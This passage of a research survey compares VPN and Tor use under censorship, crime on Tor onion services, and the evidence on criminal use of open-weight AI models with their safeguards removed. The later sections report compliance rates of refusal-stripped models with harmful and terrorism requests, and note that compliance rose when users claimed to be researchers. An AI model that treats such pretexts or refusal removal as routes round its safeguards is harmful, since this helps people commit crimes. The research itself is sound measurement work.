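- In June 2026, the polling agency got 74.4%.

The 82% figure is about right, or a little high, as a share of internet users rather than of all Iranians. The June 2026 survey was the largest, with 4,060 interviews, but a government ministry commissioned it and the interviews were face to face. Iran has outlawed unauthorised VPNs since February 2024, so some people may not have wanted to admit to using one. Filterwatch suggests that others were worn out by blocking that had made the free tools less reliable.

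Russia is somewhere in between. The most detailed recent study, by the digital rights group RKS Global and the Witness Research Centre, used three focus groups, an interview with the head of user support at Amnezia VPN, and direct observation. These methods are useful for learning how people behave, but not for estimating how many use VPNs. The study quotes a figure of 36%, which Antipov (2026), in *VPN как коммунальный платёж*, traces to one expert's remark in a newspaper about "demand" for VPNs. Polls are a better source for estimates. In April 2026, 40% of 1,600 people polled by Russian Field said they had used a VPN, and Kolomychenko (2026), in *Kremlin Struggles to Solve a VPN Problem of Its Own Making*, puts the share among those aged 18 to 45 at more than half. CNews' *MAR Consult* (2026) reports that in a June survey by the research company MAR Consult, 52% of respondents said they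 used one, about half of them regularly.

Download counts are much less reliable, because people install several VPNs in case one stops working, as The Moscow Times' *As Kremlin Cuts Off the Internet, VPNs Become a Way of Life* (2026) points out. Russians downloaded five popular VPN apps 35.7 million times in about a year, but the five most-used services had only 7.3 million active users at the end of 2025. VPN use may also have peaked. By July 2026, Meduza (2026) was reporting that users frustrated by unstable connections were giving up.

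### What do people want from a VPN?

The most common reason Russian users gave MAR Consult, at 61%, was to reach blocked sites and services. Another 19% wanted foreign prices and services, 19% wanted streaming that is restricted by country, and 14% mentioned privacy. "Blocked sites" covers both Instagram and an exiled newspaper, so the poll doesn't show how much of this use is political. The RKS Global participants mostly thought of a VPN as a way back to services they were used to, and most said they didn't care about cybersecurity.

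The Straits Times' *Two phones and an app* (2026) describes an interior designer in a Moscow café who turns on her VPN to chat with friends abroad on WhatsApp, then turns it off to buy a train ticket because the railway's website rejects VPN users. A social media marketer in Russia's far east told the Moscow Times that she needs a VPN for her job.

Filterwatch's *The Right to Internet* is based on 20 interviews in Iran during the internet shutdowns. One interviewee was a trader who made his living on foreign cryptocurrency exchanges. Another missed the puzzle game she used to play before going to sleep, and her mother, who lived alone, could no longer video call two sisters in the United States. Several people missed ChatGPT, which they had used for work and schoolwork.

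A 2018 industry analysis found that 54% of VPN users in China wanted better entertainment. Some may not know they are getting round censorship. Batke and Edelson quote a media researcher, Patrick Boehler, who explains that people can buy a box online, connect it to their Wi-Fi and watch foreign streaming services on television without thinking about the law.

Nobody has a good estimate of the political share in any of these countries. The closest evidence is the browsing data from Chen and Yang's experiment. Among students who were given only free access and actively used it, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites. Across the study, 77% of the men and 62% of the women used the tool to look at pornography at least once. But the researchers couldn't see what students searched for on Google or watched on YouTube, where some may have come across politics. These were also comfortable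 students in peacetime, and Iranians during a war may well want news more.

People who want news may still not read it if reaching it is a nuisance. In July 2026, about a tenth of Russians got news from Telegram channels, half the share that did before the government blocked the app, according to Levada Center's *Основные источники информации и доверие им в июле 2026 года* (2026). At least two in five Russians had a tool that could in principle have restored their access to those channels. Either the tools didn't work well enough or people didn't care enough to turn them on.

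### Why film fans are useful to activists

A tool with almost no political users can still protect the few it has, if many other people use it. Suppose that 1,000 activists in a city use a VPN, along with 100,000 people who want to watch films. A police officer who finds a VPN on somebody's phone has about a 1% chance of having found an activist. If only the activists used VPNs, the same discovery would be close to proof. Tor's developers make this argument for having many different kinds of users.

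The film fans also pay for the service. The RKS Global participants described their VPN subscription as a household expense like the internet bill, and many shared their access keys with family and friends. TechRadar's *Kremlin's war on the global web* (2026) describes cooperatives of dozens of people whose fees pay for a server. In one arrangement from the focus groups, someone with technical skills ran the server for people they knew personally. An activist in such a group gets a working connection, and someone to fix it, without having to contact a political organisation.

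A large market also attracts developers, whose work a few thousand dissidents probably would not pay for on their own. Kolomychenko writes that when Russia began blocking VPNs, many foreign ones stopped working reliably because they had been designed for privacy. Emigrant Russian programmers then built new ones to beat Russian blocking, and they usually release an update soon after each new block.

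Ordinary users also make repression harder. According to Kolomychenko, the Russian censor is now fighting the habits of tens of millions of people, many of whom do not oppose the Kremlin. Similarly, Chen and Yang think China tolerated most circumvention tools at the time because so many businesses relied on them.

Having many users doesn't always protect a tool or the people who use it, though. One provider told researchers that once a service in China becomes widely known, the censors notice it and block it. Large numbers also give users little protection where the police treat possession of the tool as an offence, as they have in Xinjiang. And the number of users could fall quickly if the state raised the penalty. Participants in the RKS Global study named only two things that would make them stop using VPNs: an end to the blocking and criminal punishment for getting round it.

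### The Beijing experiment

To test whether uncensored access changes what people think, Chen and Yang recruited 1,807 undergraduates at two Beijing universities in late 2015, 1,490 of them from the elite one. They didn't mention circumvention tools when recruiting, to avoid attracting mainly students who already wanted one. They set aside the students who already had a tool and randomly assigned the rest to four groups.

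| Group | Students | What they received |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 185 | Nothing |
| Encouragement only | 328 | Newsletters and quizzes about foreign news, but no tool |
| Access only | 313 | A circumvention tool, free for 18 months |
| Access and encouragement | 650 | The tool, the newsletters and the quizzes |
| Existing users | 331 | Nothing, but followed for comparison |

The tool was one of the best on the market, cost $25 a month and took less than a minute to set up. It recorded each student's visits to foreign sites under an anonymous number, and the students knew this. Chen and Yang surveyed everyone at the start, after six months and after 18 months. By the last survey, 1,372 students remained, which is why some summaries give the experiment's size as about 1,400. Students were no more likely to drop out of one group than another.

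Free access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of the access-only group ever activated the tool, despite repeated reminders. Chen and Yang had also given 100 students a free subscription to Youku, a Chinese video service, and 86% of them activated it within a week, so the students were evidently reading their messages. Those who used the tool spent virtually no time on foreign news sites, and this didn't change over the months.

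The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters that introduced them to blocked news sites and explained that these often reported events differently. Their reading barely changed. For the next two, students could earn $2.50 for each of four quizzes whose answers were on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Those who had activated the tool went from almost nothing to 5.6 minutes a week on the site. For comparison, paying subscribers in the United States spent about 13 minutes a week there.

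The students kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. Their reading rose sharply when there were revelations to follow, such as when the Panama Papers exposed the offshore wealth of politicians around the world and of Chinese leaders' relatives. They also began to spend more time on Wikipedia, which nobody had paid them to visit. When the free subscription ran out, 23% of this group paid to renew it at a discount, and 52% either renewed or planned to buy another tool. Nearly 21% of the access-only group also intended to renew, although they hardly read foreign news, so some of the demand was evidently for Google and entertainment.

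Chen and Yang think the main obstacle was that students underestimated how much they would learn from foreign news, even though almost all of them knew that China censored the internet. Fear seems a weaker explanation, since $2.50 was enough to overcome it. Habit may also have played a part, and the experiment couldn't fully separate its effect from that of underestimating foreign news.

Reading the news changed the students' opinions a good deal. Compared with students who hadn't been exposed to it, those who received both access and encouragement:

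- correctly answered 0.9 more questions out of seven about recent censored events;
- were 42% more likely to have heard of protests in Hong Kong, Taiwan and mainland China;
- rated their trust in the central government 1.58 points lower on a ten-point scale;
- expected the Chinese economy to grow by 5.9%, about 0.9 percentage points less than the others did.

These students were more accurate about censored events, but they became too pessimistic about the Chinese stock market and too optimistic about American growth. People in China may also hide their distrust of the government in surveys, so Chen and Yang let half the students answer in a way that concealed their individual opinions. About 70% of that half said they did not completely trust the central government, compared with 69% of those who answered directly, so there was little sign of students hiding their views.

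Political action changed much less. The students talked about politics somewhat more, but they were no more likely to report protesting or voting in local elections. They were, however, much more likely to want to leave the country. About 21% of the unexposed students planned to apply to graduate school abroad, and access with encouragement raised this share by 13.5 percentage points.

The news also didn't spread far among students. If one student followed foreign news and knew about a censored event, a roommate was on average 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too. Chen and Yang used these results in a simple model of the student population. In the model, giving everyone free access would raise the share who knew about the Panama Papers by just three percentage points. Encouraging everyone as well would raise it by another 30, to 98%. They warn that the government would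 probably intervene before then.

All of this evidence comes from privileged students in two unusually eventful years, before the worst of the VPN crackdown. The effects might be larger for people who start out knowing less. In the experiment, students from poorer families and those whose parents were not Communist Party members changed their views more.

### When people suddenly want access

A government can create the demand that Chen and Yang had to pay to create. In 2018, William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts published a study of China's sudden block on Instagram in September 2014, during the Hong Kong protests. The block led millions of people to get VPNs so they could keep using Instagram. Chen and Yang note that many of them then visited other blocked websites for the first time. Some read banned political pages on Wikipedia and followed Chinese activists on Twitter.

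Russia repeated the mistake on a larger scale. Its censors began blocking websites systematically in 2012 and assumed that few people would bother to evade them. According to Kolomychenko, they were right until 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine and started restricting popular services such as Instagram and Facebook, and VPNs became a mass product. Interest rose again when the government slowed Telegram at the start of 2026, and Russians downloaded VPNs more than nine million times in March.

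A crisis can have the same effect without a new block. A 2022 study by Keng-Chi Chang, Hobbs, Roberts and Zachary Steinert-Threlkeld found that more people in China got round censorship during the first coronavirus outbreak to find out about the disease. Once they had access, they also read about unrelated subjects that the government had censored for years. The Geedge data show a smaller example in Xinjiang, where WhatsApp use on one network rose sharply for about three weeks around the anniversary of the Tiananmen massacre in June 2023. Batke and Edelson don't know why, but suspect that a new tool or a technical change briefly let the traffic through. If so, many people had already wanted to use WhatsApp.

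The average number of users in a quiet month is therefore a poor measure of a circumvention tool's value. A tool that people use to watch television most of the year may matter politically for two weeks, if they already have it by then.

### Does access lead to protest?

Chen and Yang's students became more critical of their government without becoming more likely to protest. A 2020 study of Russia's 2011 protests by Ruben Enikolopov, Alexey Makarin and Maria Petrova suggests a reason. VK, the country's biggest social network, had spread early to the home towns of people who happened to study alongside its founder, so the researchers could compare similar cities with more and fewer users. A 10% increase in users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%.

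VK apparently did this by making it easier for people to organise. It doesn't seem to have turned them against the government, since support for the government was higher where more people used it. VK was an open network in a country that censored the internet lightly at the time, so we can't assume a VPN would have the same effect. But the two studies are consistent, because the Russians had a disputed election to be angry about and a way to find each other, while the students in Beijing had new information but nobody to protest with.

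Uncensored media can also help a regime. Chen and Yang cite research that found East Germans who could watch West German television became more supportive of their own government.

### What this suggests about AI

If uncensored AI spreads like VPNs, most people will use it for homework, work and fun, and a good, free censored chatbot will satisfy many of them. Iranians who lost ChatGPT in the shutdowns turned to GapGPT, a domestic chatbot that a 17-year-old student called not completely terrible but not very useful either. People in that position have a reason to look for something better. People in China already have capable chatbots, and may feel as little need for a foreign one as the students in Chen and Yang's study felt for a foreign newspaper. Demand for uncensored AI could therefore be weakest in the countries with the best censored chatbots.

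The experiment also suggests that publishing a model's weights won't by itself do much for political freedom among the general public. Newsletters telling students what was available had little effect. Getting students to use it a few times worked, at a cost of at most $10 each. "We need to tell people where to look," Yang said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019). The result is mildly encouraging for the Human Rights Foundation's training camps, where activists practise on their own projects, though activists are very different from students who had never thought to read foreign news.

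An activist who runs a model on her own laptop has less need to blend in with other users than someone using a VPN or an encrypted AI service. But people who run models for fun or business still help her by testing models, writing guides and fixing the software. Most ordinary users don't need an unfiltered model, so she may get many of these benefits from models that still refuse some requests.

The comparison is least reliable for predicting what people will learn. A newspaper's front page shows readers things they hadn't thought to ask about, while a chatbot mostly answers the question it gets. Chen and Yang believe that censored news spread so slowly between roommates partly because the uninformed didn't know what to ask. Someone who has never heard of the Panama Papers is unlikely to ask a chatbot about them. On this view, uncensored AI would change fewer minds than an uncensored newspaper.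 It might change more if its answers include things users didn't ask about, such as an honest paragraph about 1989 for a student who wants help with a history essay. Nobody has tested this, but Chen and Yang's design would suit it well. Researchers could give one group a censored chatbot, a second an uncensored one, and a third the uncensored one with a few suggested questions, then test what each group knew a year later.

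We learn little from this evidence about activists who already know that the government is lying to them and want help writing a leaflet, building a database of prisoners or safely contacting 200 people at short notice. The Russian study suggests that this kind of practical help with organising may do more for protest than information does. It would hardly show up in statistics on what most users do. Even an accurate survey finding that 95% of people using private AI used it for homework and entertainment would leave out most of what matters about the other 5%, including how many of them were criminals.

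## How much crime do anonymity networks carry, and where does the harm fall?

Surveys of VPN users tell us little about criminals, who have no reason to admit their crimes. Researchers know more about Tor because they can run some of its relays and measure the traffic. *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network* (Jardine, Lindner and Owenson, 2020) estimated that on an average day about 6.7% of Tor's users connect to onion services, the hidden sites that include drug markets and forums for child abuse material. The share was higher in free countries than in repressive ones.

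### Counting users at the entrance

The operator of a Tor user's first relay, or entry node, can see her internet address, and so roughly which country she is in. The operator can't see which site she visits, but can infer from her traffic pattern whether it is an onion service or an ordinary website, because the two kinds of connection are set up differently.

In *Who commits crime on Tor?*, Wells reports that researchers used data from entry nodes covering about 1% of Tor users between December 2018 and August 2019. They sorted these users into those who connected to onion services and those who visited ordinary websites. They couldn't see which onion sites people visited or what they did there, so they counted onion-service users as probably harmful based on earlier studies, which had found that much onion traffic goes to drug markets and abuse sites.

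They then compared countries using ratings from Freedom House, an American organisation that scores political rights and civil liberties.

| Freedom House rating | Share of Tor users who connect to onion services |
|---|---|
| Free | 7.8% |
| Partly free | 6.7% |
| Not free | 4.8% |

The overall figure of 6.7% is an average across countries and days, so Liechtenstein seems to count as much as the United States. Lindner points out in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?* that some small, free countries have unusually high shares, so the share among all Tor users may be somewhat different. If it is close to 6.7%, and Tor has the two million daily users that Wells mentions, about 134,000 people connect to onion services each day.

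Jardine, Lindner and Owenson inferred from these results that the countries hosting most of Tor's relays, and the Tor Project itself, "plausibly" suffer a disproportionate share of the harm. Lindner describes two groups among the countries with the most Tor users. In the United States, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, a somewhat higher share of users visit onion services. In Iran, Russia and China, the overwhelming majority use Tor for ordinary websites, where they can read the news largely free of surveillance.

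The Tor Project objected that the study treats all onion services as illicit and all ordinary browsing as innocent. Both criticisms are fair. Tech4Humanity Lab's *Journalism Targeting on the Dark Web* lists seven news outlets that run onion services and together publish in 40 languages. The study would classify anyone who reads them there as a harmful user, and a fraudster who uses Tor to log in to someone else's bank account as a harmless one.

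Lindner accepts that some onion services are harmless, but he thinks only someone "willfully naïve" could miss that most of the traffic goes to content that is bad for society. He isn't much worried about adults buying marijuana, so he doesn't regard all the illegal activity as equally serious. Some evidence suggests that ordinary Tor use is mostly harmless. To prevent abuse, Wikipedia blocks people from editing through Tor, but NYU's *Tor users* reports that Tor users' contributions were as valuable as those of other groups. The study's two errors bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

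### A share of users is not a share of harm

Suppose the 6.7% of Tor users who visit onion sites were all criminals and the rest were not. Tor would then have about 14 ordinary users for each criminal, and its harms and benefits would balance if the average criminal did 14 times as much harm as the average ordinary user gained. Someone who pays for new images of child abuse does far more harm than 14 people gain by avoiding advertisers. But if Tor keeps even a few of those 14 out of prison, its benefits could outweigh that harm.

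The harm is also very uneven within the 6.7%, which includes people who run abuse forums, people who buy cannabis and people who open a page out of curiosity and leave. The figure counts connections, which are not crimes in themselves, so it gives a forum's owner and a curious visitor the same weight.

The gap between free and not free countries is only three percentage points. On the same reasoning, the balance would tip at about 12 to 1 in free countries and 20 to 1 in countries that are not free. The claim that Tor's benefits fall mainly in repressive countries depends less on that gap than on how much more ordinary browsing through Tor is worth to people there. An American who reads a newspaper through Tor gains some privacy, while an Iranian may be able to read one that she couldn't otherwise get.

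A lower share of Tor users visiting onion services doesn't necessarily mean less crime. Two cities of the same size could each have 48 people who visit onion services. If one city is free and another 567 people there use Tor for ordinary websites, the onion share is 7.8%. If the other city's government blocks popular sites and 952 people use Tor to reach them, the share is only 4.8%, even though the number of onion visitors is the same.

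Older data suggest that this is not the whole explanation. *Tor, what is it good for?* (Jardine, 2016) compared Tor use with political repression in 157 countries from 2011 to 2013. It found more use in very free and very repressive countries than in those in between. Use was higher at the free end. Going from a country as free as the United States to one about as repressive as Venezuela was associated with roughly 23,700 fewer connections per 100,000 internet users a year through Tor's publicly listed relays. Going from Venezuela's level to that of Uzbekistan, one of the most repressive countries, was associated with only about 6,100 more. If free countries had both more Tor users per head and a higher share visiting onion services, they probably also had more onion visitors per head. But the two datasets are at least five years apart.

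Jardine argued that the U-shaped pattern arises because people in repressive countries need anonymity to exercise basic rights, while people in free countries can use Tor at little risk for whatever they like, including crime. He couldn't test this because he had no data on motives. Repression alone also explained only about 5% of the variation in the use of bridges, Tor's unlisted relays. The 2020 study fits his explanation but doesn't establish it, because it also lacks direct evidence of why people used Tor.

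Entry-node data also show where the users are, which may not be where their victims are. A drug bought in Germany probably does most of its damage there, but a German who downloads abuse images may be harming a child on another continent, and malware can hit victims anywhere. We can say with some confidence that suspicious use is more common in free countries, but we are much less certain that most of the victims live there.

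### What is on onion services?

For *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users*, Nurmi, Paju and colleagues (2024) collected text from 176,683 onion addresses between 2018 and 2023. They took 10,000 addresses for each year, removed duplicates and looked for child abuse material by reading a sample of pages, searching for telltale phrases and training a classifier. About a fifth of the distinct websites shared such material. For 2023, the three methods gave estimates between 16.2% and 23.8%. A smaller study in 2013 had found 17.6%, so the problem seems neither new nor shrinking.

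They also studied 110 million search sessions on Ahmia, a search engine for onion sites, and found that users were explicitly looking for abuse material in 11.1% of them. The data can't establish what share of users did so, though people often repeat the figure as 11.1% of users. The logs don't connect sessions by the same person, who may search only once or every night for a year.

*Snorkeling in dark waters* (Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela, Pastrana Portillo and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) reports rather different results from a crawl of more than 25,000 onion sites. About 82% of the pages were copies of others, since a single market may use dozens of addresses. Of the unique sites, 74.4% were dedicated to activities linked to cybercrime. The researchers found child abuse material on 159 sites, which make up at most about 3.5% of the unique sites, since some of the 159 may be copies.

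One study found a fifth and the other a few percent, probably in part because their crawls started from different places. Rodriguez Barredo-Valenzuela and colleagues entered keywords from underground forums in onion search engines and followed links from the results. This was a good way to find cybercrime, which was their aim, but it means their 74.4% doesn't represent onion services in general. They presented the 159 sites as a case study, so the true number in their data may be higher.

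No crawl can solve this problem completely, because Tor has no list of its onion services. Höller and Mayrhofer (2025), in *Evaluating Onion Address Collection Methods*, put the total at around 800,000 and explain that nobody can visit one without knowing its address. Researchers are therefore much more likely to find a drug market, which advertises its address to attract customers, than a dissident group that may give its address only to members. Private messaging apps such as Briar also use onion services whose addresses nobody publishes.

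Höller and Mayrhofer gathered 482,614 addresses, the largest known collection, and checked them against records of active services. They could identify just over a quarter of the active services, but these accounted for 66% of successful lookups. So studies of published sites cover most of what people use, but the other third of lookups could be for almost anything.

Visits are harder to measure than sites. Jardine cites an earlier finding by Gareth Owen and Nick Savage that more than 80% of visits to onion services went to child abuse sites. That figure is based on requests for onion addresses, which programs make as well as people, so it doesn't measure the share of human visitors who went to those sites.

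### An experiment with fake forums

In *Measuring onion website discovery and Tor users' interests with honeypots*, Paju, Abdullah and Nurmi (2026) tried to count only people. In March and April 2025, they built honeypots, which are fake sites that researchers or police set up to see who tries to use them. The honeypots were forums on eight themes, each in English, German, Finnish and Russian, with links placed among Ahmia's search results and on two text-sharing sites.

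The links did not reveal the forums' themes. Visitors saw a forum's supposed purpose only after solving a puzzle that keeps out automated programs. The same page had a form for logging in or creating an account, which only recorded the attempt. Each theme therefore got roughly 2,100 visitors, and the researchers could compare how many tried to log in or register.

| Theme of the fake forum | Login attempts | Share of all attempts | Attempts per 100 solved puzzles |
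|---|---|---|---|
| Child abuse material | 2,504 | 37.67% | 116 |
| Violence | 1,361 | 20.47% | 65 |
| No clear purpose | 699 | 10.51% | 33 |
| Malware | 689 | 10.36% | 31 |
| Stolen goods | 486 | 7.31% | 24 |
| Illegal firearms | 456 | 6.86% | 21 |
| Illegal drugs | 228 | 3.43% | 11 |
| Forged items | 225 | 3.38% | 11 |

The 6,648 attempts are events, not people, so they don't show that 38% of Tor users want child abuse material. The abuse forum had more attempts than solved puzzles, so some visitors must have tried several times. Since the login never worked, the most determined may have kept trying. The researchers also offered no obviously lawful site, such as a newspaper, for comparison. The closest thing to a baseline is the forum with no clear purpose, where 33 attempts per 100 solved puzzles suggest that many people will try to log in to almost any site.

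All 6,648 attempts also came through Ahmia. To be counted, someone had to be using Tor for onion sites, look for them with a public search engine, choose Ahmia and click on an unexplained link to a login page. Most Tor users never get past the first step. Ahmia also blocks searches for child abuse material, so experienced offenders probably go elsewhere. Paju and colleagues suspect that their study attracted less experienced people. They also suggest that interest in drugs was low because serious buyers already know where the markets are.

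The comparison between themes is still useful, because chance decided which forum each person reached. Among people who click on such links, the abuse forum drew about 11 times as many attempts as the drug forum. Paju and colleagues also cite an analysis of payments to dark web shops in 2021, in which sexual abuse brought in the most revenue, about $94 million. So the worst material on Tor is fairly common and easy to find. Nurmi and colleagues found it through 21 of the 26 most popular onion search engines.

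### Do police still catch people on Tor?

Investigators do identify people who use or run onion services, mostly without breaking Tor. *Onion Services in the Wild* (Tippe and Tippe, 2024) examines how they did so, using documents from 136 American court cases. Investigators searched homes or other physical evidence in 73% of the cases, worked undercover in 66% and physically followed or watched suspects in 59%. Only three cases involved an attack on Tor itself, and all three stemmed from the same attack.

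Drug sellers have to mail their drugs, and investigators used physical surveillance in 92% of the cases against them. Other suspects gave themselves away online. One had published an encryption key registered to an email address, and a search for the address led investigators to a Facebook account. People who only download abuse images leave fewer traces, so the police sometimes hacked them. In two large operations, investigators used abuse sites to infect visitors' computers with malware that identified them.

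Tippe and Tippe drew their cases from Department of Justice press releases, so they can explain how police catch people but not how often. Recent arrests give a rough idea of the scale. In Operation TorNado, police from 14 countries arrested 354 sellers and buyers between May 2025 and October 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). The operation targeted people who had traded on five markets that the authorities had already shut down. One of them, Archetyp, had more than 600,000 users (Lahousse, 2026, *Markt dicht, jacht open, 354 darkwebaanhoudingen*). That is about one arrest for every 1,700 users of Archetyp alone, although many of the accounts may have been inactive or duplicates.

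South China Morning Post's *Norway police says 28 arrested in international child porn operation* (2026) reports the arrest of 28 men in seven countries who had paid for access to abuse forums with Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to be hard to trace. Even fairly careful offenders can therefore be caught, but the chance of arrest still looks low for an ordinary buyer or viewer.

Ordinary police methods work just as well against activists. A secret police force can follow a protest organiser, recruit her friends or search her home without knowing anything about Tor. But suspicious use of Tor is most common in free countries, where courts can restrain the police. Ordinary police work is therefore a better answer to Tor's harms than it would be if most offenders lived under governments that use the same powers against dissidents.

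### Judging a tool that can't tell its users apart

Tor's designers can't ban dangerous users and keep the rest, as a company could if it knew which 7% of its customers were dangerous, so they have to weigh the total benefit to users against the total harm. A low share of bad users is little reassurance if a few of them do terrible things, and the same is true of a published AI model.

Designers who can't exclude particular users can sometimes remove a feature those users depend on. The 2013 study of onion services recommended that Tor stop developing them. By the 2020 estimates, removing onion services would directly affect about 7% of users in a typical country, and people in Iran or China could still read blocked websites. It would also hurt news outlets, whistleblowers and private messaging apps. Researchers can find the crimes easily but can barely see these other uses, so the harm from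 a ban is hard to estimate.

Services that people use on an anonymous network can also provide some control. Three onion search engines respond to searches for abuse material by showing only links to self-help programmes, which they can do without identifying anybody. They also showed these searchers a survey, and 48% of those who answered the question said they wanted to stop, though people who answer may be unusually willing to change. Someone who runs an AI model on a laptop doesn't go through a service that could intervene in this way.

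The people harmed by anonymity networks and the people who benefit from them also have very different political influence. When Jardine wrote his earlier paper, the American government was the Tor Project's largest funder. American voters can complain to their representatives about drugs and child abuse, but an Iranian who needs Tor can't vote in American elections. Politicians who listen only to their own citizens will tend to underestimate Tor's benefits. Activists' organisations hear mostly from dissidents, so they will tend to underestimate the harm.

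Some of the crime would happen even without Tor. Offenders were already sharing abuse material widely on peer-to-peer networks by 2011, and drug dealers can use encrypted messaging apps. Nobody has measured Tor's marginal risk, meaning the harm that would not occur without it.

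## What crime has been traced to AI models without safeguards?

Researchers can at least measure traffic on Tor. A model running on a laptop sends none, so most of the evidence about criminals' use of unfiltered models is indirect. It also varies in strength, and news reports tend to blur the differences. From weakest to strongest, a finding may establish that:

- a model complies with a harmful request;
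- its answer would actually help someone do harm;
- a criminal used it;
- a victim suffered as a result.

Evidence that connects an unfiltered model to a victim is scarce, except for AI-made images of child abuse. There is plenty of evidence that unfiltered models comply with criminal requests, and a good deal of evidence that criminals use AI of some kind. Neither by itself shows that anyone was harmed, because malware written by a model may not run and a fraudster's well-written message may not be believed.

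### Why deleting unfiltered models achieves little

The most detailed count of unfiltered models is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the security research company 10a Labs. It covers Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs found 3,471 original unfiltered models and 8,164 copies that people had compressed or repackaged to run on ordinary computers.

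Deleting an original model from Hugging Face does little because its copies stay up. One person alters a model and publishes it. Somebody else, often with no connection to the first person, compresses it and publishes the result under their own account. The model may then appear on a second website, from which a popular program can install it with a single command. Each original had 2.4 copies on average, but other people made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models.

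Three accounts made 52% of the copies, so a website would slow the spread more by acting against those three than by pursuing a thousand producers. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it had published. 10a Labs writes that those models survive elsewhere but doesn't say how many it could still find.

Totals from other researchers depend heavily on what they count. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 unfiltered models, about three-quarters of them compressed copies. The most popular, with more than 19 million downloads, is the basic version of Mistral 7B, which was released without moderation. Most people who downloaded it probably wanted an ordinary starting point for their own projects.

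Downloads are also a poor measure of users, because the same person may download a model again for every new machine. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, counted 43.1 million downloads across 8,608 collections of modified models, while one ordinary model from Alibaba had 38.4 million.

Producers published about 89 original unfiltered models a month until late 2025, when a new program made removing refusals much easier. Afterwards they published about 338 a month. But the number of applications using these models had started to climb several months earlier, when the models became easier to install. The fourfold increase in models therefore doesn't imply a fourfold increase in use, let alone in crime.

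### What programmers build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an unfiltered model. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots made up 37% of the total, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing programs 16%.

The 25% classed as "malicious" included hacking, fraud and malware, but also any content that specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include a good deal of legal pornography. No application fell into a harmless category, so a program that summarises documents counted as ambiguous at best.

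An AI model sorted the applications in a single pass, and nobody checked its decisions against human judgement. It classified each application using only what the developer had published, which can be misleading. A student may give a toy program a menacing name, and a careful criminal may describe a fraud tool as marketing software. A tool for breaking into computers may belong to a criminal or to a security tester hired by a company to test its defences.

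10a Labs used GPT-5 to classify applications by what they were for, but the model's accuracy on this task is unknown. When Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to decide whether models had complied with harmful requests, it agreed with his own judgement on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a smaller model for a harder task, sorting discussions on cybercrime forums by how people were using AI. About 80% of the discussions it flagged were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong category. Judging what an application is for is closer to this task than to Sokhansanj's, though GPT-5 is a much stronger model than the one Hughes, Collier and Thomas used.

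Human reviewers reached a much lower figure. Two security professionals working with Lin and colleagues spent seven days reading GitHub projects and found 229 applications that used unfiltered models. They judged 14 of these (6%) malicious and most of the rest benign. All 14 were for erotic role-play or explicit stories, not hacking. This review used different categories, and it came earlier, so the true share may have risen since. Still, if human reviewers rechecked a few hundred of 10a Labs' applications, that would quickly settle much of the disagreement.

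Few of these applications seem popular. GitHub users can star projects they like, and the 1,643 applications had just over 11,600 stars in total, an average of about seven each. Commercial websites may matter more. Lin and colleagues found 52 that ran on unfiltered models, including 37 that offered erotic role-play and 10 that offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play site had more than 14,000 active users and had reportedly offered scenarios involving child abuse. It had renamed its open-weight models so users couldn't tell where they came from.

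### Will the models help, and are their answers any good?

Sokhansanj sent 50 harmful requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Size made little difference, and some models small enough to run on a good home computer complied as readily as others five times as large.

This is solid evidence that removing safeguards works, but the test counted partial answers as compliance and didn't measure whether the answers would help anyone commit a crime. Because Sokhansanj designed some of the requests around China's AI regulations, which restrict political speech, the 80% may include a few answers that a dissident would want.

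Someone who wants a scam letter usually needs only a model that won't refuse to write it. For malware or explosives, the model's answer also has to be correct, and a beginner can't easily tell whether it is.

In July 2026, counter-terrorism specialists published a pilot benchmark that also tried to measure how useful models' responses were. They collected nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, to requests for help with terrorism. Around a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. Compliance with the same technical request rose from 17% to 42% when users said they were researchers. Two models with their refusals removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

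Among models with their safeguards intact, openness was a poor predictor of safety. The two safest were Claude, which is hosted, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi. Unlike with Claude, though, anyone can remove Falcon3's refusals.

Each test was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user might well get more. But the specialists graded only the text, not whether someone could use it to carry out an attack, which also takes materials, practice and nerve. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse its designers had listed. Whether AI could help someone kill very large numbers of people, for example with a biological weapon, is a separate question with its own evidence.

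Reports of extremist use are mostly anecdotes. NPR describes a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about the explosives needed to destroy a famous building. This is evidence that someone in the chat room had heard of such models and liked the idea, but it doesn't establish that the answer was correct or that the person had explosives.

The organisation behind the terrorism benchmark also keeps a list of real plots and attacks in which the perpetrators used AI for help. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30, which involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The published totals don't separate hosted models from unfiltered ones, or show how many of the attacks would have failed without AI. NPR notes that people have also planned mass violence with popular chatbots, despite their safeguards.

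### AI-made images of child abuse

The best evidence of harm from open-weight models concerns AI-made images of child abuse. In *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) trace the turning point to 2021 and 2022, when developers first released open-source image generators. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, found more than 20,000 suspected AI images on one dark web forum in a month. It judged 27% of them illegal under British law.

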